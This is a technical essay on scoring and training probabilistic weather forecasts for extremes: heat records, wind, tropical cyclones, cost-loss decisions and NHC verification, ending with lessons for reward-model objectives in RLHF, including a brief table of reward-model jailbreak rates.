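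The main score is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the CRPS beyond a chosen threshold but includes every case, whether or not the weather passed that threshold. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than IFS-ENS with the threshold at the old record and 55–62% better with it two units beyond the record. At ten days, their advantage was 2–10% at the record and 26–46% two units beyond it.

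Only 28 cases over land, each one grid cell at one time, passed the two-unit threshold, which is too few to conclude that AI models get better as heat becomes more extreme. IFS-ENS also did badly on these cases because it overpredicted them. Two days ahead, its probabilities added up to 8.3 times as many such records as occurred. Some of its false alarms may arise because the thresholds came from ERA5, which has a somewhat different climate from IFS-ENS. Even so, the AI advantage on the more extreme heat records largely remained when the researchers checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0.

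An ensemble can forecast too many very large records and still forecast too few records under a different definition. The other heat study, in which IFS-ENS forecast too few, checked against HRES-fc0 on a much finer grid and counted every record, however small the margin.

For wind, the advantage shrank as the lead time and the margin beyond the old record grew. Two days ahead, at the old record, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and FGN scored 16–19% better than IFS-ENS. Ten days ahead, at two units beyond the record, U-Cast and FGN were nearly 5% worse than IFS-ENS, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. GenCast-mini was worse than IFS-ENS for wind throughout, though the researchers caution against extending this result to the full-size model.

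Good tail scores also coexisted with wrong total probabilities. The table gives these totals for heat two units beyond the record, two days ahead.

| Ensemble | Forecast events per event that occurred |
|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | 8.31 |
| GenCast-mini | 2.52 |
| U-Cast | 2.22 |
| FGN | 0.68 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 |

All four AI ensembles scored far better than IFS-ENS, yet two of them forecast more than twice as many events as occurred, and the other two forecast about a third too few. A skill score measures only improvement over a baseline, so an inaccurate forecast can score well if the baseline is poor. For wind at the same margin ten days ahead, FGN forecast 5.3 times as many events as occurred, whereas smoothing would produce too few. FGN was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, which has about twice as many wind records as ERA5, and this may explain some of the excess. But GenCast-mini, trained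 only on ERA5, forecast 6.9 times as many events as occurred.

The researchers also split each improvement between cases where a record occurred and cases where none did. For heat records two days ahead, FGN's threshold-weighted CRPS was 21% better than that of IFS-ENS, and about 99% of the gain came from cases without a record, where FGN gave less probability to one. When records did occur, FGN's ordinary CRPS was 3% worse, but a comparison limited to those cases may favour an ensemble that exaggerates extremes. Fewer false alarms are useful because people stop acting on warnings that keep proving wrong, but they do not help people when a heatwave does occur. For the most extreme cold records, by contrast, most or all of the gain came from days when a record occurred, and FGN's average tail error on those days was about half that of IFS-ENS.

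### Tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* covers 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, the researchers compared IFS-ENS with versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they compared IFS-ENS with FGN and the operational GenCast, both fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. Each forecast started 12 hours before the storm's first wind report.

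Earlier studies usually measured the distance between a storm and the average of the positions predicted by the ensemble members. That average can lie where no member puts the storm, for example when the storm turns north in half of the members and continues west in the other half. The researchers instead turned the members' predicted positions into a smooth probability map and scored each ensemble by the probability density at the storm's true position.

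Enough ensemble members tracked the storm in 41 of the 53 cases from 2025. FGN gave the true positions a higher probability density than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of those 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN's density was higher than GenCast's for 61%. Results for the earlier storms were closer, with GenCast ahead of IFS-ENS on 68% and FourCastNet 3 ahead of it on 58%. FGN was also best at placing the strongest winds, in a comparison that considered only where each forecast's strongest winds were, regardless of their speed.

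The score leaves out members in which the storm never formed or the tracking program lost it, which were 34% of IFS-ENS members in 2025 and 21% of FGN members. The study also includes only real storms, so it does not measure how often each ensemble produced a cyclone where there was none.

In 2025, FGN and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak compared with HRES-fc0 at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% on average. The AI ensembles also had too little spread. The highest wind at a given place over a whole forecast exceeded every member's forecast too often.

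### Why peak winds stayed weak

FGN and GenCast are trained to predict a distribution rather than an average, so their objectives do not favor weak storms the way squared error on a single forecast does. If their storms are still too weak, there are several other possible explanations.

One explanation is the training data. ERA5's cyclones are too weak, and those of FGN and GenCast stayed close to them in strength even after fine-tuning. According to the study, this suggests but does not prove that ERA5 has a lasting influence. The training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the GenCast version trained only on ERA5 produced weaker peak winds than ERA5 itself.

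Smoothing fits FGN poorly. Its global wind maps had more fine detail than HRES-fc0, so it did not simply blur the peaks away.

The design of the test probably adds to the shortfall. The test used storms that later became hurricanes and started the forecasts early in each storm's life. Even a perfect ensemble would include some members in which the storm stayed weak, and those members lower the average peak wind. The test also measured the peak inside a fixed box around the storm's actual track, which leaves out members whose storm went elsewhere. But IFS-ENS had little bias on the same test, so the design cannot account for most of the difference.

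Rarity may partly explain this. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of grid points in global simulations, and their strongest winds cover much less. FGN and GenCast both minimise a loss averaged over the globe, so errors in a rare part of the distribution raise that loss very little. Heat records are much more common, which may be why FGN's tail calibration was good for heat.

### How much the CRPS rewards a small probability

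The river with a 5% chance of rising from 2 m to 8 m shows how weak the reward is. Suppose a forecaster gives the flood a probability $q$ when its true probability is $p$. The CRPS adds up the squared error in probability over the 6 m between the two levels, so its expected value is

$$6\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right].$$

If a flood has a probability $p$ of 5%, a forecaster who ignores it has an expected score of $6p$, or 0.300. Reporting the true probability lowers this to 0.285. The improvement is $6p^2$, so it shrinks with the square of the probability, from 0.015 for this flood to 0.0006 for one with a 1% chance.

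The table compares the CRPS with two other scores. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only levels above the 6 m barrier. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for all three.

| Forecast chance of a flood (true chance 5%) | CRPS | CRPS above 6 m only | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.100 | infinite |
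| 0.1% | 0.299 | 0.100 | 0.346 |
| 1% | 0.295 | 0.098 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 0.095 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.215 |

On average, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalizes a forecast that gives a flood zero probability as much as one that gives it twice its true probability, even though the two errors have very different consequences for people living behind a flood barrier.

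Counting only levels above 6 m cuts both the score and the gain to a third, so the relative gain stays at 5%. But a real river also varies from day to day around its ordinary level. If uncertainty about ordinary levels adds 0.45 to the CRPS, a correct flood probability improves the total by only 2%, and a slightly better forecast of ordinary levels would improve it more. The threshold-weighted score excludes everything below 6 m, which restores the relative gain to 5%.

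The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when a forecaster assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Understating a small risk tenfold raises the expected penalty by about $1.4p$ under the logarithmic score and by about $4.9p^2$ under the CRPS for this river, so the logarithmic penalty shrinks much more slowly as the event becomes rarer.

That severity makes the logarithmic score hard to use with ensembles. As shown earlier, 50 perfect members will all miss a 1% event about 60% of the time, and counting members then gives the event a probability of zero. If it happens even once after such a forecast, the average score becomes infinite. Developers can avoid this by assuming a smooth shape for the distribution, as the cyclone researchers did for storm positions. This is feasible for one position or one wind speed but much harder for a weather map with millions of values.

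### Training with more weight on the tail

A developer can add weight to the tail without rewarding exaggeration, provided the weight depends on the level and not on the outcome. The weighted CRPS is

$$\int w(z)\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\right)^2dz.$$

At each level $z$, the best forecast is still the true probability, whatever the weight $w(z)$. Setting $w$ to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it gives the threshold-weighted CRPS.

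Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, tested this on two-day-ahead wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They trained small statistical models that turn the output of the Met Office's physics-based ensemble into a distribution of wind speeds. They first tried the improper alternative, multiplying the whole CRPS of each case by a weight that rises with the observed wind. On the windiest cases, the resulting model's CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained in the ordinary way. Over all cases, its Brier score for strong winds was 18% worse, because it forecast them far too often. Weighting squared error by outcome causes the same flaw in deterministic forecasts, as described earlier.

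The threshold-weighted CRPS avoided that problem but brought only modest gains. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, training on it improved the tail score by about 1.3% on average, but worsened the ordinary CRPS by 3.6% for one of the two distribution shapes tested and 2.9% for the other. A loss that combined the ordinary CRPS with 20 times the threshold-weighted one achieved nearly the same tail score and worsened the ordinary CRPS by only about 1.6–1.8%. Models trained on only a few stations did not reliably improve their tail scores, and higher thresholds required more stations.

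In theory, a model that can represent the true distribution and has enough data should learn that distribution under any strictly proper score, with no trade-off between accuracy in the tail and elsewhere. A simple model cannot match the whole distribution, so fitting the tail better makes it less accurate elsewhere, and the weight used in the score determines where the errors fall.

*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The study used linear models and neural networks to forecast wind two days ahead at stations in the Netherlands. A linear model trained only on levels above 12 m/s was much better than the ordinary version at speeds above 15 m/s, but much worse at moderate speeds. The best neural networks, trained with a gentler, tuned weight, improved somewhat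 above 12 m/s and were not noticeably worse below it. However, the linear model trained on strong winds still had the best scores above 17 m/s, where there were few cases and the uncertainty was large.

### Penalizing tail miscalibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found a more basic problem with ordinary CRPS training. They trained the same neural network 100 times on British wind data, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and were all well calibrated overall, but for winds above 12.5 m/s, some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. Choosing among them by CRPS would in effect leave calibration in the tail to chance.

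The researchers then added a second term to the CRPS during training, either a direct measure of how far the forecasts are from tail calibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS. They tested both versions on a linear model, the neural network, which forecasts a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero, and a generative network, which has no preset distribution shape. The table shows the change in each error on new data, so negative numbers are improvements.

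| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration error | Tail calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail calibration penalty | +4.8% | +187% | −65% |
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +0.1% | +14% | −45% |
| Neural network | Tail calibration penalty | +0.1% | +16% | −2% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +0.1% | −10% | −49% |
| Generative network | Tail calibration penalty | +1.0% | +42% | −57% |
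| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +0.2% | −1% | −49% |

The calibration penalty improved the tail most for two of the three models, but it consistently worsened calibration in ordinary weather. The linear model's 187% increase is less serious than it looks because its overall error was small to begin with. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS nearly halved the tail error of all three models with almost no worsening of CRPS, so it seems the safer choice. Both terms also made the tails of the 100 neural networks much more alike.

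All of this evidence comes from small models that correct wind forecasts at individual stations. A model such as FGN forecasts millions of values at once and feeds its output back in at every step, so the same change to its loss might affect it differently. A threshold of 12.5 m/s is also moderate, since about one wind observation in 40 exceeds it.

### What scores cannot reveal about tails

Better weights do not remove the problem completely. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts by how their tails behave in the limit. Two forecasts can have completely different tails but arbitrarily close expected scores.

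Their proof uses mixtures of distributions. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and a forecaster reports a mixture that gives 99.9% of the weight to that distribution and 0.1% to a normal distribution ten times as wide. The true chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million, but the forecast chance is about 1 in 3,200, more than a thousand times too high. The expected CRPS is only about three parts in a million worse than the best possible score. Giving the wide distribution less weight reduces this difference further, but the wide distribution still determines the forecast's tail far enough out.

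If the example is reversed, so that the mixture is the truth and the forecaster reports the plain normal distribution, the forecast understates the probability of such an outcome by a factor of a thousand. The loss in CRPS is the same as before. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to a tail that is too thin, but the theorem applies to every proper score, including this one.

The theorem applies to features whose value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values. One example is the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the probability of ever larger outcomes falls. Single-value forecasts of such features have no consistent loss either. Conditional value-at-risk also lacks one, but it can be scored fairly together with the matching quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, under mild conditions, no finite set of well-behaved functionals makes this possible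 for the extreme value index. Allen, Koh and colleagues pointed out that weighted scores share the limitation and proved that using a whole class of scores together does not remove it, which was one of their reasons for proposing tail calibration as a separate check.

The result concerns only behaviour in the limit, beyond any fixed level. The chance that a river will pass 6 m is an ordinary probability, which the Brier score can assess fairly, although the number of events limits such a test. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists both difficulties among its limitations, noting that small differences in score need not mean similar tails and that judging rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

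In the river example, suppose one forecaster reports the true flood probability, $p$, and another always reports zero. The expected difference in their average CRPS reaches twice its standard error after about $16(1-p)/p$ independent cases. That is 304 days for a 5% chance and about 16,000 for a chance of 1 in 1,000, or roughly 16 floods either way. Neighbouring grid cells and consecutive days are not independent, so the 28 cases of extreme heat in *Beyond the record* may come from only a few separate heatwaves.

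## From a forecast to a warning decision

Someone deciding whether to prepare for a flood needs to know how likely the flood is, what preparing costs and how much damage preparing would prevent. A forecast water level does not give the probability of a flood. Meteorologists study such choices with the cost-loss model, which gives a rule for when to act and shows how much money people can lose by relying on a forecast of the mean.

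### When protection pays

Let $p$ be the probability of the event. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the event occurs, and $L$ is the loss that protection would prevent. Acting costs $C$ for certain, while doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so protection pays when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

A warehouse stands behind the 6 m barrier in the earlier example, where the river has a 5% chance of reaching 8 m. Suppose moving the stock upstairs costs $1,000 and a flood would destroy $50,000 worth of stock. The owner should move the stock whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. At 5%, doing nothing costs $2,500 on average, while moving the stock costs $1,000.

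The best forecast under squared error is 2.3 m, far below the barrier, so an owner who relies on it alone leaves the stock in place. Over 100 such days, that owner loses 250 on average, while an owner who moves the stock every time loses 100.

The second owner moves the stock needlessly on 95 of those days. This policy is still cheaper, because a needless move costs 1, while a flood costs 49 more if the owner hasn't moved the stock.

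### One forecast for users with different costs

The right decision depends on the user as well as the river. The table shows the average daily cost for four owners who each stand to lose 50 but pay different amounts for protection. The 8 m forecast is the 99th percentile, which some of the modified losses described earlier would produce.

| Cost of protection | Should act above | Trusts a forecast of 2.3 m | Trusts a forecast of 8 m | Uses the 5% probability |
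|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2% | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 40% | 2.5 | 20 | 2.5 |

A single forecast level is either above the barrier or below it, so all four owners would make the same choice if they relied on it. But only two of them should move their stock. To make the cheaper choice, each owner needs the probability that the level will exceed the barrier.

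A forecaster could tailor a single value to one user by issuing the quantile at level $1-C/L$, which exceeds the barrier height when the chance of a flood exceeds $C/L$. The owner who should act above a 2% chance needs the 98th percentile, 8 m here, and the owner who should act above 10% needs the 90th percentile, 2 m.

Users might instead apply a lower trigger to the mean. This river has only two possible levels, so its mean is $2+6p$ metres, where $p$ is the chance of flooding. A 2% chance gives a mean of 2.12 m, and an owner who knew this could move the stock whenever the forecast passed that level. But the same rule would make the owner move stock needlessly beside a river that was certain to stand at 2.3 m. The rule works only where a given mean always implies the same risk.

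### The economic value of a forecast

Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves a user with a given ratio of cost to loss. If $E$ is the user's average expense, it is

$$\text{REV}=\frac{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

The baseline, $E_{\text{climate}}$, is the expense of someone who knows only how often the event occurs and so either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. A forecast that leads to the same expense as this baseline has a value of 0, and a perfect forecast has a value of 1.

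Suppose that in 1,000 days the river has a 5% chance of flooding on 100 days and no chance on the rest, which makes five floods on average. Without a forecast, the warehouse owner would pay 1,000 to move the stock every day or lose 250 by never moving it, so the baseline is 250. With a perfect forecast, the owner would move the stock five times and pay 5. With the correct probabilities, the owner would move it on the 100 risky days and pay 100, so the forecast's relative economic value is (250 − 100)/(250 − 5), or 0.61. A forecast of the mean is 2 m on safe days and 2.3 m on risky days, so it never reaches the barrier. An owner who takes it literally would never move the stock, so its relative economic value is zero, even though no other forecast has a lower expected squared error.

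In their paper on FGN, Alet and colleagues calculated this value for forecasts of extreme surface temperature and wind in 2023, at one, five and seven days ahead. Their highest threshold was the 99.99th percentile for the same place, month and time of day in 24 years of ERA5. Each combination has only about 730 values, so the threshold is practically the highest of them, and the test resembles tests on local records. FGN matched GenCast for temperature and did better for wind. Both are AI ensembles, so this doesn't show how either compares with IFS-ENS.

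The same team, Alet and colleagues, made that comparison for hurricanes in *Nature* in August 2026. They used WeatherNext Cyclones, the Google DeepMind model described earlier, which uses FGN's method. Its 50-member forecasts of hurricane-force winds (64 knots or more) were worth significantly more than those of IFS-ENS at every ratio of cost to loss.

Increasing the ensemble from 50 to 1,000 members helped most when protection cost little relative to the loss. For a user who should act at a probability of 1 in 1,000, the larger ensemble was more valuable seven days ahead than the smaller one was five days ahead. Such a user should act on a 1% risk, but as shown earlier, a 50-member ensemble misses a 1% event more often than not.

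### Averaging an ensemble back into one forecast

An ensemble loses much of this value if someone averages its members before passing the forecast on. In the 178-storm benchmark from *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the IFS-ENS forecasts for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 split at intermediate lead times into distinct clusters of positions, which an average position cannot represent.

Suppose 60% of an ensemble's members predict that a storm will hit port A and 40% predict that it will hit port B, 400 km away along a straight coast. The average landfall is 160 km from A and 240 km from B, where no member predicts landfall. This average has the lowest squared error, with a root mean square distance of 196 km from the actual landfall, against 253 km for a forecast of port A. Hurricane centres usually score forecasts by average distance, which favours port A (160 km against 192 km), much as absolute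 error favours the median. Neither forecast shows that port B has a 40% chance of being hit.

Averaging wind maps also understates strong winds. If 30% of the members predict 90-knot winds for a town and the others predict 20 knots, the average is 41 knots, well below hurricane force. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by finding the storm in each member first, then averaging the positions and peak winds. This preserves the storm's strength when the members differ only in its location.

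The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around its forecast track that is wide enough to have contained two thirds of the official forecast errors over the previous five years, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in the Center's *Forecast Verification Report*. The width does not depend on how much the ensemble members disagree, so in 2026 the five-day circle has a radius of about 370 km for every Atlantic storm, whether it is easy or hard to predict. An ensemble can distinguish easy storms from hard ones. For Hurricane Milton in 2024, the WeatherNext Cyclones members stayed close together, correctly indicating days ahead that the landfall location was fairly certain.

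### AI models at the National Hurricane Center

Google DeepMind has published live cyclone forecasts since June 2025 and supplied experimental ones to the Center during that year's Atlantic season, the first in which the Center used AI weather models in real-time forecasting. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the Center and its partners tested the models before forecasters began consulting them alongside their existing tools. Forecasts from some AI models did not arrive reliably in time for routine use.

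The Center compares its official forecasts, which human forecasters write, with the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble. The table gives average errors for 2025 from the Center's verification, with distances converted to kilometres.

| Region | Lead time | Track: official | Track: DeepMind | Peak wind: official | Peak wind: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 1 day | 58 km | 49 km | 9.3 knots | 9.4 knots |
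| | 3 days | 151 km | 123 km | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots |
| | 5 days | 312 km | 321 km | 20.4 knots | 21.9 knots |
| Eastern Pacific | 1 day | 51 km | 51 km | 7.9 knots | 8.6 knots |
| | 3 days | 97 km | 84 km | 10.5 knots | 12.9 knots |
| | 5 days | 207 km | 162 km | 14.2 knots | 16.7 knots |

DeepMind's model was generally at least as good on track, while the official forecasts were at least as good on peak wind at these lead times. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same storms. The two sets of forecasts are also not fully independent, because the forecasters could consult DeepMind's output. Cangialosi and Martinez, who helped write the verification report, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did Hogsett.

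By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's lead on track had grown. Its five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), which uses figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's peak wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and a bias-corrected consensus of several models did best on wind. The article also warns that ECMWF's AI ensemble still forecasts hurricanes that are too weak, because ECMWF's correction covers only its single AI forecast. The chance of hurricane-force winds taken directly from that ensemble would probably be too low.

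People who have to act on a forecast need more than a low average error. Hurricane Lowell passed close to the western islands of Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest average track error for the storm, but the early ones jumped back and forth, while the official forecast track shifted steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

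Officials cannot easily start, cancel and restart an evacuation, so the Center accepts slightly less accuracy in return for steadier forecasts. It should do this only up to a point, because if forecasters spread a large change over several updates, the early updates understate the change the forecasters already expect, and places newly at risk lose time to prepare.

### False alarms and small probabilities

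An ensemble lets its users decide how many false alarms to accept, which a single forecast does not. For the rapid intensification of storms, a forecaster can issue an alert when a few members predict it, which catches more cases but raises more false alarms, or wait until most of them do. In a test by Alet and colleagues, WeatherNext Cyclones reached a critical success index of 0.5 at its best alert threshold, compared with just under 0.3 for the other individual models.

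That index weights misses and false alarms equally, which doesn't suit every user. The warehouse owner who moves the stock on 100 days and is right on five has an index of only 0.05, even though no other policy costs less.

The Center made both kinds of mistake in its 2025 forecasts. It underestimated how rapidly Hurricane Erick would strengthen before landfall in southern Mexico, and it predicted strengthening that did not occur for Jerry, in the Atlantic.

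The simple model includes the cost of each needless precaution but assumes that everyone responds to the next warning. People may stop responding if most warnings are false alarms. For example, suppose a flood service faces 100 days with a 5% chance of flooding and 10 days with a 50% chance. Its users are warehouse owners with the same costs as before: 1 for protection and 50 for an unprotected flood.

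If the service warns only on the 10 most dangerous days, half its warnings are false alarms. Suppose 90% of owners respond. The average cost per owner is 34 over the warned days and 250 over the others, or 284 in all. If the service warns on all 110 days, about 91% of its warnings are false alarms, but the average cost is still lower than 284 if more than 55% of owners respond. If protection costs 2 instead of 1, more than 74% must respond for warning on all 110 days to be cheaper.

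In this example, the wider policy can therefore remain worthwhile despite a considerable loss of trust, but if the response fell to 55%, the cost on the 10 most dangerous days would more than triple, from 34 to 118. The cost-loss model cannot show how people actually react to false alarms, so the flood service would need evidence of this before choosing a policy.

Small probabilities are hard to act on, even for someone who accepts that acting on them is worthwhile on average. A business owner who moves stock whenever the chance of flooding is 5% has a 49% chance of seeing no flood in the first 14 moves. In that case, the owner has paid for 14 moves without preventing any damage. An official who orders evacuations on the same basis has to defend each one in public.

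The forecast probability may also be wrong. In the tests described earlier, IFS-ENS's two-day forecasts predicted the most extreme heat records 8.3 times as often as they occurred. With an error of that size, a forecast of 5% would mean a true risk of about 0.6%, and the warehouse owner should leave the stock where it is. Users who act at low probabilities therefore depend heavily on calibration, and rare events provide the least evidence for checking it.

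Acting in stages often helps. The Center issues a hurricane or tropical-storm watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds, and a warning about 36 hours before. Cheap steps, such as checking pumps or fuelling vehicles, have a low ratio of cost to loss, so a probability too low to justify an evacuation can still justify them.

Waiting can also be sensible. If the warehouse owner could learn tomorrow for certain whether the flood was coming, and could still move the stock at twice today's price, waiting would cost 0.1 on average, compared with 1 for moving the stock today. A city that needs two days to evacuate may not be able to wait.

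### Running physics-based and AI models side by side

Hurricane forecasters have long averaged several models, which helps more when the models' errors are less correlated. For two forecasts with equally large errors, averaging reduces the root mean square error by 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by less than 3% if the correlation is 0.9. Hogsett says AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which also gives forecasters a better idea of the range of possible outcomes. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were no more correlated with those of the physics-based models than the physics-based models' errors were with one another, and often less.

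Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to versions of the Center's consensus forecasts improved them by 28% on average for track and 6% for peak wind. The track result is weak evidence for keeping physics-based models, because the AI model by itself was much better than the old consensus. The peak wind result is stronger evidence, because WeatherNext Cyclones by itself did worse than the old consensus at long lead times, but combining the two beat the old consensus out to five days.

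The Center's own figures support this. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, one version of HAFS, the specialised physics-based hurricane model, had an average five-day wind error of 12.0 knots, compared with 14.2 knots for the official forecasts and 16.7 knots for DeepMind's model.

Some researchers also want to keep physics-based models as protection against unprecedented weather. In Tandon's article, Erich Fischer of ETH Zurich calls the results of Zhang and colleagues a "warning shot" against replacing those models too quickly, since warning systems most need accurate forecasts just before record-breaking weather. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne says the results justify running physics-based models despite the enormous computing power they need. But the results came from deterministic AI models, and later AI ensembles did much better on records, so the results are now a weaker argument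 for running both kinds of model. The differences in their errors remain a good reason to run both, as does the fact that most AI models still start from an analysis made with a physics-based model.

Combining models is becoming easier. Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was open-sourcing its cyclone model, which should help other centres run it alongside their own.

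But because a consensus is an average, it can hide a disagreement that people on the coast need to know about. In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin in the Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models had at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model indicated the western Panhandle from the start. Hogsett cautions against judging any model by a single storm, and before landfall forecasters could not know which forecast was right. An equal average of the two would have pointed to the coast of Mississippi or Alabama, between the two places the models had identified as at risk.

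## Specifying objectives for AI systems where rare failures matter

An average can hide a serious risk in any trained system, not only in a hurricane forecast. Evidence from weather forecasting suggests five rules for developers choosing a training objective or a test. These rules are inferences, and research on reward models, reinforcement learning and chatbot safety shows how well they apply beyond forecasting.

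### Five rules for choosing an objective

1. Name the functional before choosing the loss. A network trained on squared error reports a mean whether or not its users want one. Developers can try a loss on a small case with known probabilities, such as the river with a 5% chance of flooding, and check whether the best forecast under that loss would be any use. Changing the loss won't help a network that lacks the information to see the flood coming, and some functionals have no loss of their own.
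2. Keep the distribution until the costs have been applied, because the cost of the average outcome is not the average cost. Suppose wind damage rises with the cube of the speed, and the wind is equally likely to reach 10 or 30 m/s. The average wind, 20 m/s, would do 8,000 units of damage, but the average damage is 14,000. If the two calculations agree, as they do when cost is proportional to the outcome, the mean is enough. The benefit depends on calibration, since a wrong distribution gives a wrong cost.
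3. Do not select training or test cases by their outcome without also counting false alarms. A simple check is to enter a forecaster who always predicts disaster. If it scores well, the test is faulty. The drawback of a representative sample is that it may contain no disasters at all.
4. Report tail calibration beside the average score, and do so for several training runs. Rare events limit this check too, because a handful of cases cannot show whether a small probability is right.
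5. Check whether the training data contain the extreme at full strength. For tropical cyclones, this means comparing ERA5 with independent estimates of each storm's intensity. No archive can pass the test for an event that has never happened.

*Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (Puetz, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the fourth rule from outside weather forecasting. The researchers trained networks on nine tasks, such as estimating heart rate or air pollution from sensor data. For fine-particle pollution, the average absolute error was 38 over all cases, but 185 when every part of the range of pollution values counted equally. Performance on rare values also varied strongly between training runs.

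However, their balanced score gives more weight to cases with rare outcomes, so by the third rule it can reward exaggerated forecasts. It is better used as a warning sign than as the only basis for choosing a model.

### How reward models merge disagreeing raters

A reward model is a network that scores another AI system's outputs as a substitute for human judgement. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual model gives each response $a$ a single score $u(a)$ and assumes that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

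$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, this single score ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater would prefer the response to another one chosen at random. Squared-error training on the raters' actual utilities (how much each response is worth to them) would give the mean utility instead.

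The two rankings can differ when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out, which greatly harms the few who need them.

Suppose each rater's utilities across all possible responses follow a standard normal distribution. Response A has a utility of 0.5 for 95% of raters and −6 for the other 5%. Response B has a utility of 0.3 for everyone.

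| Response | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Pairwise training ranks A first, but squared error would rank B first. If A were ten times as harmful to the 5%, its mean would fall to about −2.5 but its Borda count would stay the same. This partly reverses the lesson from weather, because a mean at least falls in proportion to the harm, while pairwise choices record only which response each rater preferred.

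The mean is still not always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They also show that the two rankings agree when raters' opinions vary in the same way for every response. Otherwise, no method can always recover the mean-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Developers may therefore specify the functional they want but be unable to identify it from their data.

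### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. The training data combined two sets of comparisons, one in which raters chose the more helpful response and one in which they chose the less harmful. The models did not receive labels showing which set a comparison came from.

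The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful output. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response that raters found more helpful when the request was harmless.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
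|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The jailbreak rate fell when responses were ranked by the 1st percentile of the distribution, which marks down any response that some raters would probably dislike strongly. Producing the distribution did not lower the rate by itself. This supports keeping the distribution, but only if the later decision uses it.

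The second column matters because the model trained only on harmlessness data has by far the lowest jailbreak rate but does no better than chance on helpfulness. It resembles a forecaster who always predicts a flood. The test measured only which response the reward model preferred, so a chatbot trained on those preferences might behave differently.

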